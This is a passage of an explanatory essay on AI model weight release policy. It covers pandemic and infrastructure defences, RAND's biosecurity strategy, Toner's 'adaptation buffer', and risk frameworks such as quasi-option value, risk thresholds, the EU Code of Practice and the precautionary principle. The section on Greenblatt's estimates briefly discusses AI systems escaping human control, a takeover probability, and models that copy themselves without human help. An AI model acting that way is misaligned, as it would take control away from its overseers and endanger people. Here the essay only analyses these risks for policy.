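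Conventional germicidal lamps can injure skin and eyes, so they have to shine above people's heads. Far-UVC light has a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates living tissue, so a lamp could treat the air throughout an occupied room. In a room-sized test chamber, far-UVC lamps cut the level of airborne bacteria by 98%. That result may not carry over to a whole city, where people also infect one another in places that have no lamps. Researchers are still studying the effects of long exposure and of the small amounts of ozone the lamps produce. Few buildings have far-UVC lamps, and fitting enough buildings to slow a pandemic would take years.

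**Vaccines** arrive sooner if scientists have done most of the work before the outbreak. They can test a vaccine against one virus and adapt it when another from the same family appears, and manufacturers can keep factories ready. When Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, in January 2025, doses of an experimental vaccine were already in the country, and researchers began a trial four days later. The outbreak ended with 14 known cases, but health workers also traced and isolated contacts, so its small size does not prove that the vaccine worked.

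The Covid-19 timetable shows that preparation has to cover vaccine trials, factories and delivery as well as design. But in August 2025 the American health department announced that it was winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna developed for Covid-19.

### Keeping infrastructure running

Infrastructure defenders also need to limit the damage from a successful attack, but their main aim is to restore service before people run out of heat, water and medicine.

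**Segmentation** divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines on an undivided network, and an intruder can disable all of them. If the company splits the network into ten equal parts, and the intruder has a 10% chance of crossing into each of the other nine, the expected loss falls to 190 machines. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, American regulators required major pipeline operators to separate office computers from control systems, so that fuel could keep moving if the office network failed. Many smaller utilities in other industries have no comparable protection.

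**Offline backups** let a company rebuild its systems from copies that an intruder cannot reach. Maersk recovered from NotPetya partly because a power cut happened to protect one such copy. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had also targeted their backups. A backup that stays connected to the network may therefore be lost in the same attack, just as a single cause can defeat several layers of defence at once.

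**Spare equipment** matters most for parts that take years to replace. In the earlier example of 60 destroyed transformers, 30 spares in storage would cut the wait for the last replacement from four years to two. In a 2012 trial, American engineers moved specially designed emergency transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them running within a week. American utilities have agreements to share spares, but these work best if an attack damages only some of the member companies.

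**Manual operation** keeps a service going without its computers. Ukrainian engineers relied on it in 2015. After a ransomware attack in 2019, the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro kept many plants running by hand and refused to pay the ransom. A company loses this option if it removes its manual controls or if the last employees who know how to use them retire.

**Varied software** makes simultaneous failure less likely. If the 100 electricity companies in the earlier example used four independent programs instead of sharing one, with 25 companies on each, the chance that at least one program failed would rise from 1% to about 4% a year, but the chance that all four failed in the same year would be one in 100 million. Outages would be more frequent but smaller, and the affected companies would almost always have working neighbours to help. Variety costs money because engineers have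 to learn and patch several products. It also gives an attacker who needs only one way in more programs to search for flaws.

**Restart drills** test whether engineers can bring back a grid that has lost all power. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators begin with a few that can start alone and use them to power the rest. In April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power across almost their entire mainland. Hydroelectric plants and connections to France and Morocco helped operators restore most of it by the next morning. That failure was an accident, and nobody attacked the engineers during the restart. DARPA tested the harder case in 2018, when engineers on Plum Island, New York, practised restarting an isolated grid while another team attacked it.

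Governments can rehearse for pandemics as well. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials and experts dealt with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. They revealed gaps in capabilities and institutions. Either kind of drill is useful only if somebody then pays to fix the problems it reveals.

### RAND's layered strategy

In August 2026, RAND published a study, led by Steph Guerra, that sets out a strategy for preventing a pandemic-scale biological attack. Its nine measures follow four lines of defence: managing access to dangerous information, keeping attackers from getting materials (mainly through DNA screening), looking for signs of misuse early, and responding quickly and identifying the attacker.

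Like the other three, the fourth is meant to prevent an attack. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* notes that RAND treats public health preparedness as a deterrent as well as a response to an outbreak. Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* bases a national strategy on the same idea. An attacker who expects vaccines and cleaner air to contain an outbreak has less to gain from starting one.

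Deterrence should work best against states and organised groups with political aims. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may not care about being identified, but could still give up on a weapon that seems unlikely to spread. Deterrence also requires attackers to know about the defences and believe they work. If deterrence fails, respirators and vaccines still protect people, but a threat to identify the attacker does not.

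The strategy has drawbacks for science because RAND recommends restricting access to some biological data and design tools, which researchers now share freely and use to develop medicines. Guerra told Axios that tiered access could leave the riskiest datasets open to legitimate scientists. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) agrees with RAND that no single measure is enough, partly because people can run open models without any company's oversight.

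### Months of warning, years of building

A new capability usually appears in closed models before it appears in models that anyone can download. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should use it to build defences against what attackers will soon be able to do.

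Her argument starts from the observation that the cost of matching any given model falls quickly, even as the cost of training the best one keeps rising. If a model is capable enough to help someone attack a power grid, the danger remains after leading companies move on to stronger models. Preventing access forever would require watching more people and smaller computers every year. Delaying access is easier, and it is valuable if defenders use the time.

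Toner suggests training the people who operate infrastructure, putting new AI tools into widely used security software, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She offers these only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She also says that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner, so that work on defences starts earlier.

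The difficulty is that the buffer is short compared with the time it takes to build most defences.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Open models match closed ones on cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| First doses for half the world after the Covid-19 genome | 22 months |
| American DNA-screening rule, from its original deadline to full force | 26 months |
| Screening at 80% of DNA suppliers, if IFP's 2030 target is met | About 4 years |
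| Delivery of a large transformer | Up to 4 years |

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous capability, an open one matches it six months later, and the necessary defence takes 26 months. If work on the defence starts when the closed model appears, the public is exposed for 20 months. If open access adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people, the expected toll over those 20 months is about 16,700 deaths. Delaying the open release by five months or finishing the defence five months sooner would reduce that toll by about 4,200.

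The two options are equal only in that narrow calculation. A finished defence also protects people against natural epidemics and attacks that use closed models or stolen weights, while a delay holds back useful work with the open model. Some defences, such as respirators and spare transformers, can be prepared before any warning because they are useful against many threats. Starting before the capability appears is the most reliable way to close a gap of years.

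Toner admits that her strategy could fail. AI may advance so quickly that several threats arrive together, or a new technique may suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much more capable. In that case, there might be no buffer.

### Why governments underprepare

Many of these measures have to be in place before an attack, because nobody can fit air cleaners in every school, separate a utility's networks or train staff in manual operation in the first week of an emergency. But spending on them produces no visible result in years without a disaster. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, even though each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

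The American government distributed about 85 million N95 respirators from its stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. In March 2020 it had about 12 million, while officials estimated that the country could need 3.5 billion in one year of a severe pandemic. The new DNA-screening rule could have a similar problem, because it gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology a lot of work without guaranteed funding.

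Attackers can also adapt to defences they know about. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences could become inadequate as designing new organisms gets easier, though it judges this well beyond current AI systems. Physical measures are harder to evade. A filter removes particles regardless of the genetic sequence they carry, so an attacker would need a pathogen that spreads some other way.

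Even with good preparation, some harm is irreversible. People die before an outbreak shrinks, and a pathogen that becomes established in animals may keep returning. The model's weights also remain available, so the defences have to keep working against later attackers, who may have studied why the first attacker failed.

### Can resilience replace restrictions?

Sceptics of restrictions on open models often call preparation the better alternative. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that restricting models gains a few months at most. A longer delay would require governments to impose ever stricter controls on what people may publish and use, and a single breakthrough that made training cheap could undo them. Resilience spreads defences across many organisations, so it does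 not depend on controlling a single chokepoint.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical evidence is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, defenders improved software and patching instead of restricting computers. Automated tools later surpassed human experts at finding flaws, and although anyone could download them, people came to use them mainly for defense. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was painful and that hospitals, schools and power grids remain poorly defended.

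That history supports their case for ordinary cyberattacks, but it is evidence about typical cases. For pandemics, it is a reason to build defences early, but not to expect them to appear in time.

The biological measures Kapoor and Narayanan recommend are also mostly preventive, including DNA screening and tracking dangerous materials. Screening relies on a chokepoint and burdens suppliers before anyone is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a weapon, two of the features they object to in restrictions on AI. Screening is still easier to justify than those restrictions, because it affects a small industry whose leading firms have asked for binding rules, and it leaves most research untouched.

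Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislatures, agencies, utilities and hospitals to act together, while restricting a few AI companies may take only an executive order. They want governments to get better at the harder task of building resilience. But if governments don't, a country that rejected restrictions in favor of resilience would have neither.

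Other writers treat limits on release and societal preparation as complements. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, recommend reducing the harm from capabilities that have already spread while also trying to influence which ones spread. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, want stronger safeguards, common standards for release and better-prepared societies. Toner opposes permanent restrictions but supports short delays. Even Kapoor and Narayanan allow that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Much of their disagreement with Toner is therefore about how useful a delay of a few months is while the defences are unfinished.

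## How should a release be judged when a mistake cannot be reversed?

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights before anyone can be certain that doing so is safe. Economists, regulators and statisticians have proposed four main rules for such decisions. The rules differ in how much they rely on a record of small incidents.

| Rule | Publish if | Use of the incident record |
|---|---|---|
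| Expected value | Average benefits exceed average harms | One part of a total that rare losses may dominate |
| Value of waiting | A delay would cost more than it is likely to save | Useful if new incidents could change the decision |
| Limits on acceptable risk | Estimated risk is below a limit fixed in advance | A guide to small accidents but not to large ones |
| Precaution | No plausible route leads to ruin | Little or none, because evidence of ruin comes too late |

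### Adding up the deaths and the benefits

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made one of the few published estimates of how many people open release might kill. He estimated that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping the same abilities only in well-guarded closed models. He stressed that the figure was very uncertain.

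For two of the inputs, Greenblatt estimated that Covid-19 killed about 30 million people, far above the official count of about seven million, and that open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 with pandemics of that size would take an increase of about 0.33 points, which is too large to call "somewhat more" than 0.1.

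Larger pandemics could explain the gap, since Greenblatt says much of the risk comes from a heavy-tailed distribution of harm. For example, a 0.15% annual chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people adds 45,000 expected deaths a year, and a 0.01% annual chance of one that kills 550 million adds 55,000. More than half of the total would then come from an event expected once in 10,000 years, and that part could not be confirmed from incident records. Greenblatt did not publish such a breakdown, so his stated inputs better support a figure in the tens of thousands than one of 100,000.

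Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he estimated the yearly loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To match this, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model as a closed service, and he doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large.

Greenblatt still thought the benefits might be larger overall, because he was more worried about later AI systems escaping human control. Open weights let researchers outside the leading companies retrain a model and study its internals, which could help them learn to control more powerful models. Open models also show the public what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected death toll from takeover and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people.

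Five years at 100,000 pandemic deaths a year is 500,000 deaths, which looks small next to 1.6 billion. Open models would offset those deaths if they reduced the 1.6 billion by one part in 3,200. Nobody could measure an effect that small, or even be sure it was a reduction. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights also help outsiders build more capable AI, which he thought was probably harmful. Others objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and could do most of their work on smaller, less dangerous ones.

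Greenblatt did not campaign for open releases, which he said would cause deaths for an uncertain benefit. But he thought people mainly worried about AI takeover should not campaign against them. He expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by 50%, or survive and copy themselves without human help. He also thought the danger would be much greater once models could help design new biological weapons. The case for openness would weaken if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

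An expected-value calculation can include both frequent small losses and rare large ones, but the analyst must state how large each is. The answer here depends on two numbers nobody knows well: the chance of a deliberate pandemic and the effect of open weights on AI takeover. Ordinary misuse provides little evidence about either.

### What is a year's delay worth?

Greenblatt compared a world with open release to one without it, but a developer can also wait and decide later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a similar choice about wilderness. A government that preserves a valley can still build on it later, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. They showed that preservation has extra value if the government may learn more about what the valley is worth.

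The OECD defines what economists call quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studies a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. It finds that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

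Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being safe, in which case publishing it would bring society 100 units of benefit, and a 5% chance of having a hidden danger that would do 500 units of harm. Publishing it now is worth 95 − 25 = 70 units on average, so an analyst who compares this only with never publishing would publish. But suppose a year of testing would reveal any danger, and the delay would lose society 10 units. Waiting avoids the expected loss of 25 units, so it is worth 95 − 10 = 85 units on average, and the developer should wait.

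| Chance of danger | Chance that a substitute appears | Waiting saves | Delay costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 25 | 10 | Wait |
| 5% | 60% | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| 1% | None | 5 | 10 | Publish |

If another developer publishes an equally dangerous model during the year, waiting prevents nothing. If the chance of that is 60%, waiting saves 10 units on average instead of 25.

The tie assumes that the delay loses 10 units of benefit even if a substitute appears, but people could use the substitute for good purposes too. If it fully replaced the withheld model from the start of the year, the delay would lose only 4 units on average, and waiting would again be better. A developer that cites substitutes as a reason to publish should therefore count both the harm and the benefit that substitutes would make possible anyway.

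Waiting also has to produce useful information. If the tests would detect the danger only 40% of the time, waiting saves 10 units even without a substitute, which is again a tie. A developer that only watches for disasters learns almost nothing, because a year without a rare catastrophe is likely even if the danger has doubled. A large laboratory trial, or an attempt to retrain the model for harmful purposes, could reveal much more in the same time.

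Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the government decided. For AI models, some information arrives only after people start using them. Wide use may reveal faults that a developer's staff missed. This is an argument for some form of early access, but nobody should publish a model to find out whether it enables a pandemic.

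*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than many had recognised, but can fail if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. The original results apply most directly to all-or-nothing choices, and publishing a set of weights is close to one.

### How do other industries limit risk?

Regulators of hazardous industries often set a limit on risk that applies whatever the benefits. Neither expected value nor the value of waiting provides such a limit. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, British regulators treat a nuclear plant as unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a one-in-10,000 chance of death each year, and they treat a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, an operator generally has to keep reducing the risk until further measures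 would cost far more than they are worth.

These limits protect individuals, so they can miss a catastrophe whose expected harm is spread over a large population. Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year, divided among eight billion people, gives each person about a one-in-80,000 annual chance of death. That is in the middle range, where regulators would demand improvements but not necessarily forbid the activity.

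Some industries therefore also limit how often large accidents may happen, using a graph that plots the number of deaths against the frequency of accidents at least that deadly. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an industrial accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above one in 5,000 a year. If the permitted frequency fell tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, the limit for an accident that could kill 10 million people would be one in a billion a year, which is a million times lower than a yearly chance of 0.1%.

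The regulator set its limit for major industrial sites, and extending it to pandemics is a huge extrapolation. The risk from natural pandemics already far exceeds the extended limit, so the limit could apply only to the risk a developer adds. The calculation still shows how much stricter other industries are than a developer that publishes because nothing terrible has happened yet.

Aviation shows why AI developers cannot simply copy these methods. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight-hour. Engineers can support such a figure by testing components and calculating how they might fail together. Nobody can test a population of terrorists this way, and terrorists change tactics when the old ones stop working.

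*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how an AI capability could lead to harm, and use the result to set a limit on capability. Suppose the acceptable chance of a certain attack succeeding is one in 100,000 a year, and analysts expect 100 groups to attempt it with the model. Each group's chance of success must then stay below one in 10 million. If 1,000 groups would try, it must stay below one in 100 million.

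Most AI companies have skipped the first step. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers usually set capability limits without accounting for outside factors such as the number and nature of likely attackers. Counts of past attempts can help estimate these factors, but not a new model's effect on the success rate.

A risk limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding what risk is acceptable after it has spent a large sum on the model. But the company then has a reason to estimate the risk as low, which is easy to do when the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

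### What does the European code ask for?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

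Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They also define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on what a model can do, and state what protections each tier requires. They then add a safety margin and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, improvements made after the assessment, and people removing safeguards, all of which are especially important for open weights.

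If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not proceed until it has reduced the risk. The Code lists withholding, restricting, withdrawing and recalling the model as possible measures. Only withholding and restricting are much use for open weights. The Code also gives the example of keeping the weights private at first and widening access in stages.

Companies choose their own level of acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they at least have to choose it in advance, so they cannot change it just before a release. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. Under the Code, a company may express its risk estimate in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", so one company could use "unlikely" for a yearly chance of one in 100 and another could use it for one in 100,000.

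Under the Code, companies should review past incidents, but also build scenarios, test models and consult experts. One of its recitals invokes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from scientific data. A good incident record is therefore not enough to justify a release under the Code.

In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

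### Should a chance of ruin override everything else?

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that some risks should not enter a cost-benefit calculation. They call a loss "ruin" if nobody can recover from it, as when a gambler loses everything and has to leave the game. They would forbid any action that could plausibly cause global ruin unless its supporters could show with near-certainty that it was safe.

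Small risks build up when an action is repeated. A one-in-10,000 chance of ruin may look reasonable, but somebody who takes it 1,000 times has a 9.5% chance of ruin, and somebody who takes it 10,000 times has a 63% chance. Counting past incidents can't measure this risk, because each decision looks as safe as the last and the record contains no disasters until ruin occurs.

Ruin is not certain in the long run if the risk per action keeps falling, so the argument is weaker if defences improve between releases.

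The other reason Taleb and colleagues give is that ruin is permanent, so they treat it as an infinite loss. Any chance of it, however small, then outweighs every finite benefit. But a one-in-ten chance of ruin and a one-in-a-trillion chance also have the same infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses cannot show that the first is worse. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, such as those from natural variations of a kind the Earth has survived trillions of times, but somebody still has to judge which risks are that small.

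They reserve the principle for harm that can spread widely and cannot be reversed. They would severely limit genetically modified crops but would not apply it to nuclear power, because they consider its possible harm more contained. A contagious weapon resembles the crops, but a pandemic that killed 10 million people would not be ruin in their strictest sense, since society would recover. The strict rule applies more clearly to a threat of extinction or permanent collapse.

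In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem with cost-benefit analysis. When people judge the risk of extreme disasters from limited data, the probabilities may fall too slowly as the disasters get worse to offset the greater harm, so the expected loss has no upper limit. Economists call this the dismal theorem.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a disaster that cuts people's incomes to a tenth reduces welfare by 9 units and has a 1% chance of happening. It adds 0.09 to the expected loss. A disaster that cuts incomes to a hundredth reduces welfare by 99 units and has a 0.1% chance, so it adds 0.099. The next reduces welfare by 999 units and has a 0.01% chance, so it adds about 0.1. If the pattern continues, each worse but less likely disaster adds about the same amount, and the total expected loss grows without limit.

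Analysts usually respond by capping the loss, since even extinction is a finite loss if they put a finite value on the future. The result then depends on the cap. In the example, the expected loss is about 0.29 if the analyst stops after three steps and 0.59 after six. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The theorem is a good reason to check how much of an estimate depends on the worst case its author chose to include, but it does not show that open release is unacceptable.

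Sunstein objects that strong forms of precaution can forbid every option, since withholding a model may also lead to irreversible losses. Greenblatt's argument that open weights reduce the chance of AI takeover makes this a practical problem. If it is correct, withholding them also carries a risk of ruin, and a rule against any such risk would forbid both release and withholding.

Taleb and colleagues could reply that only well-supported routes to ruin should count. A contagious pathogen spreads by a known mechanism, whereas the benefit of open weights for controlling future AI is much more speculative. That distinction is reasonable, but it requires comparing how likely the two routes are. Precaution then means giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, and the doubts about small probabilities apply again.

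### A sequence for reviewing a release

No single rule is enough, but a reviewer can use each where it works best.

1. **Separate repairable threats from irreversible ones.** Most fraud and ordinary ransomware belong in the first group. A contagious pathogen belongs in the second, as does an attack that could destroy equipment across a whole country faster than engineers could replace it.
2. **Use incident data for the repairable threats.** The reviewer can check whether earlier open releases increased losses, and how quickly victims recovered. Expected value works reasonably well here, and average parity is relevant evidence.
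3. **Put an upper bound on capability for the irreversible threats.** Testers should retrain the model as a skilled attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and compare the upper end of the estimate with a limit fixed in advance.
4. **Check for substitutes.** The reviewer should ask which attackers could already get equivalent help, and how soon the others could.
5. **Check whether defences are ready.** A plan to expand DNA screening or stockpile respirators does not protect anyone until somebody carries it out.
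6. **Release in stages if doubt remains.** Each stage should have a stated purpose and a condition for moving to the next.

On the third step, Raman and colleagues recommend setting limits at the point where a model adds a "substantial" risk, before the risk becomes severe. They would set some limits without counting safeguards, because attackers can easily remove them. They also expect the margin to need regular adjustment as retraining gets cheaper.

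Suppose a model is good at finding software flaws and solving laboratory problems. Incident records show that after similar releases, companies patched flaws faster and lost no more money than before, so the model meets the standard for release on ordinary cyberattacks. In a laboratory trial, it makes novices 1.3 times as likely to succeed, with an upper estimate of 2.4. It does not meet the standard for biology, because the upper estimate is above the limit of 2 that the developer had set.

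The developer cannot release only the ability that passed, because the same weights contain both. It could train and test a version without the relevant biology data, or delay the release and run a larger trial. If the larger trial lowered the upper estimate to 1.7, the model would pass. If an equally helpful open model were already available, waiting would prevent much less harm, though the reviewer would have to confirm that the two models were equal in biology. Commey's model gives another reason to check who can use the substitute, since a state may have one long before a lone attacker does.

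If weak defences are the main problem, a release may only need to be delayed. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, suggest that some models too dangerous to publish at first may become safe to publish later, as safeguards improve and society becomes more resilient. A reviewer should therefore state which defence is missing and how much of it would be enough, because otherwise a temporary delay can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

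*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes two intermediate stages. A developer could let only verified researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict who can use their records. Or it could offer a sandbox, a controlled environment where researchers can experiment with a model without getting the weights.

Model weights can leak even when downloads are restricted, and the risk grows with the number of people who have them. If 500 researchers have the weights and each has an independent 0.1% yearly chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 39%. With 20 researchers, it is 2%. Giving researchers access through a sandbox instead avoids most of that risk but limits what they can do.

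Neither stage shows what attackers would do with the weights, because few verified researchers are likely to be attackers. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety, and a trial period without misuse among trusted users is even weaker evidence. The early stages are more useful for finding faults, improving tests and giving defenders time to act.

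The sequence also works only for developers that follow it. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Seger and colleagues therefore want governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough. Until governments do, a careful reviewer can prevent one developer's mistake, but another developer may still make the same mistake later.
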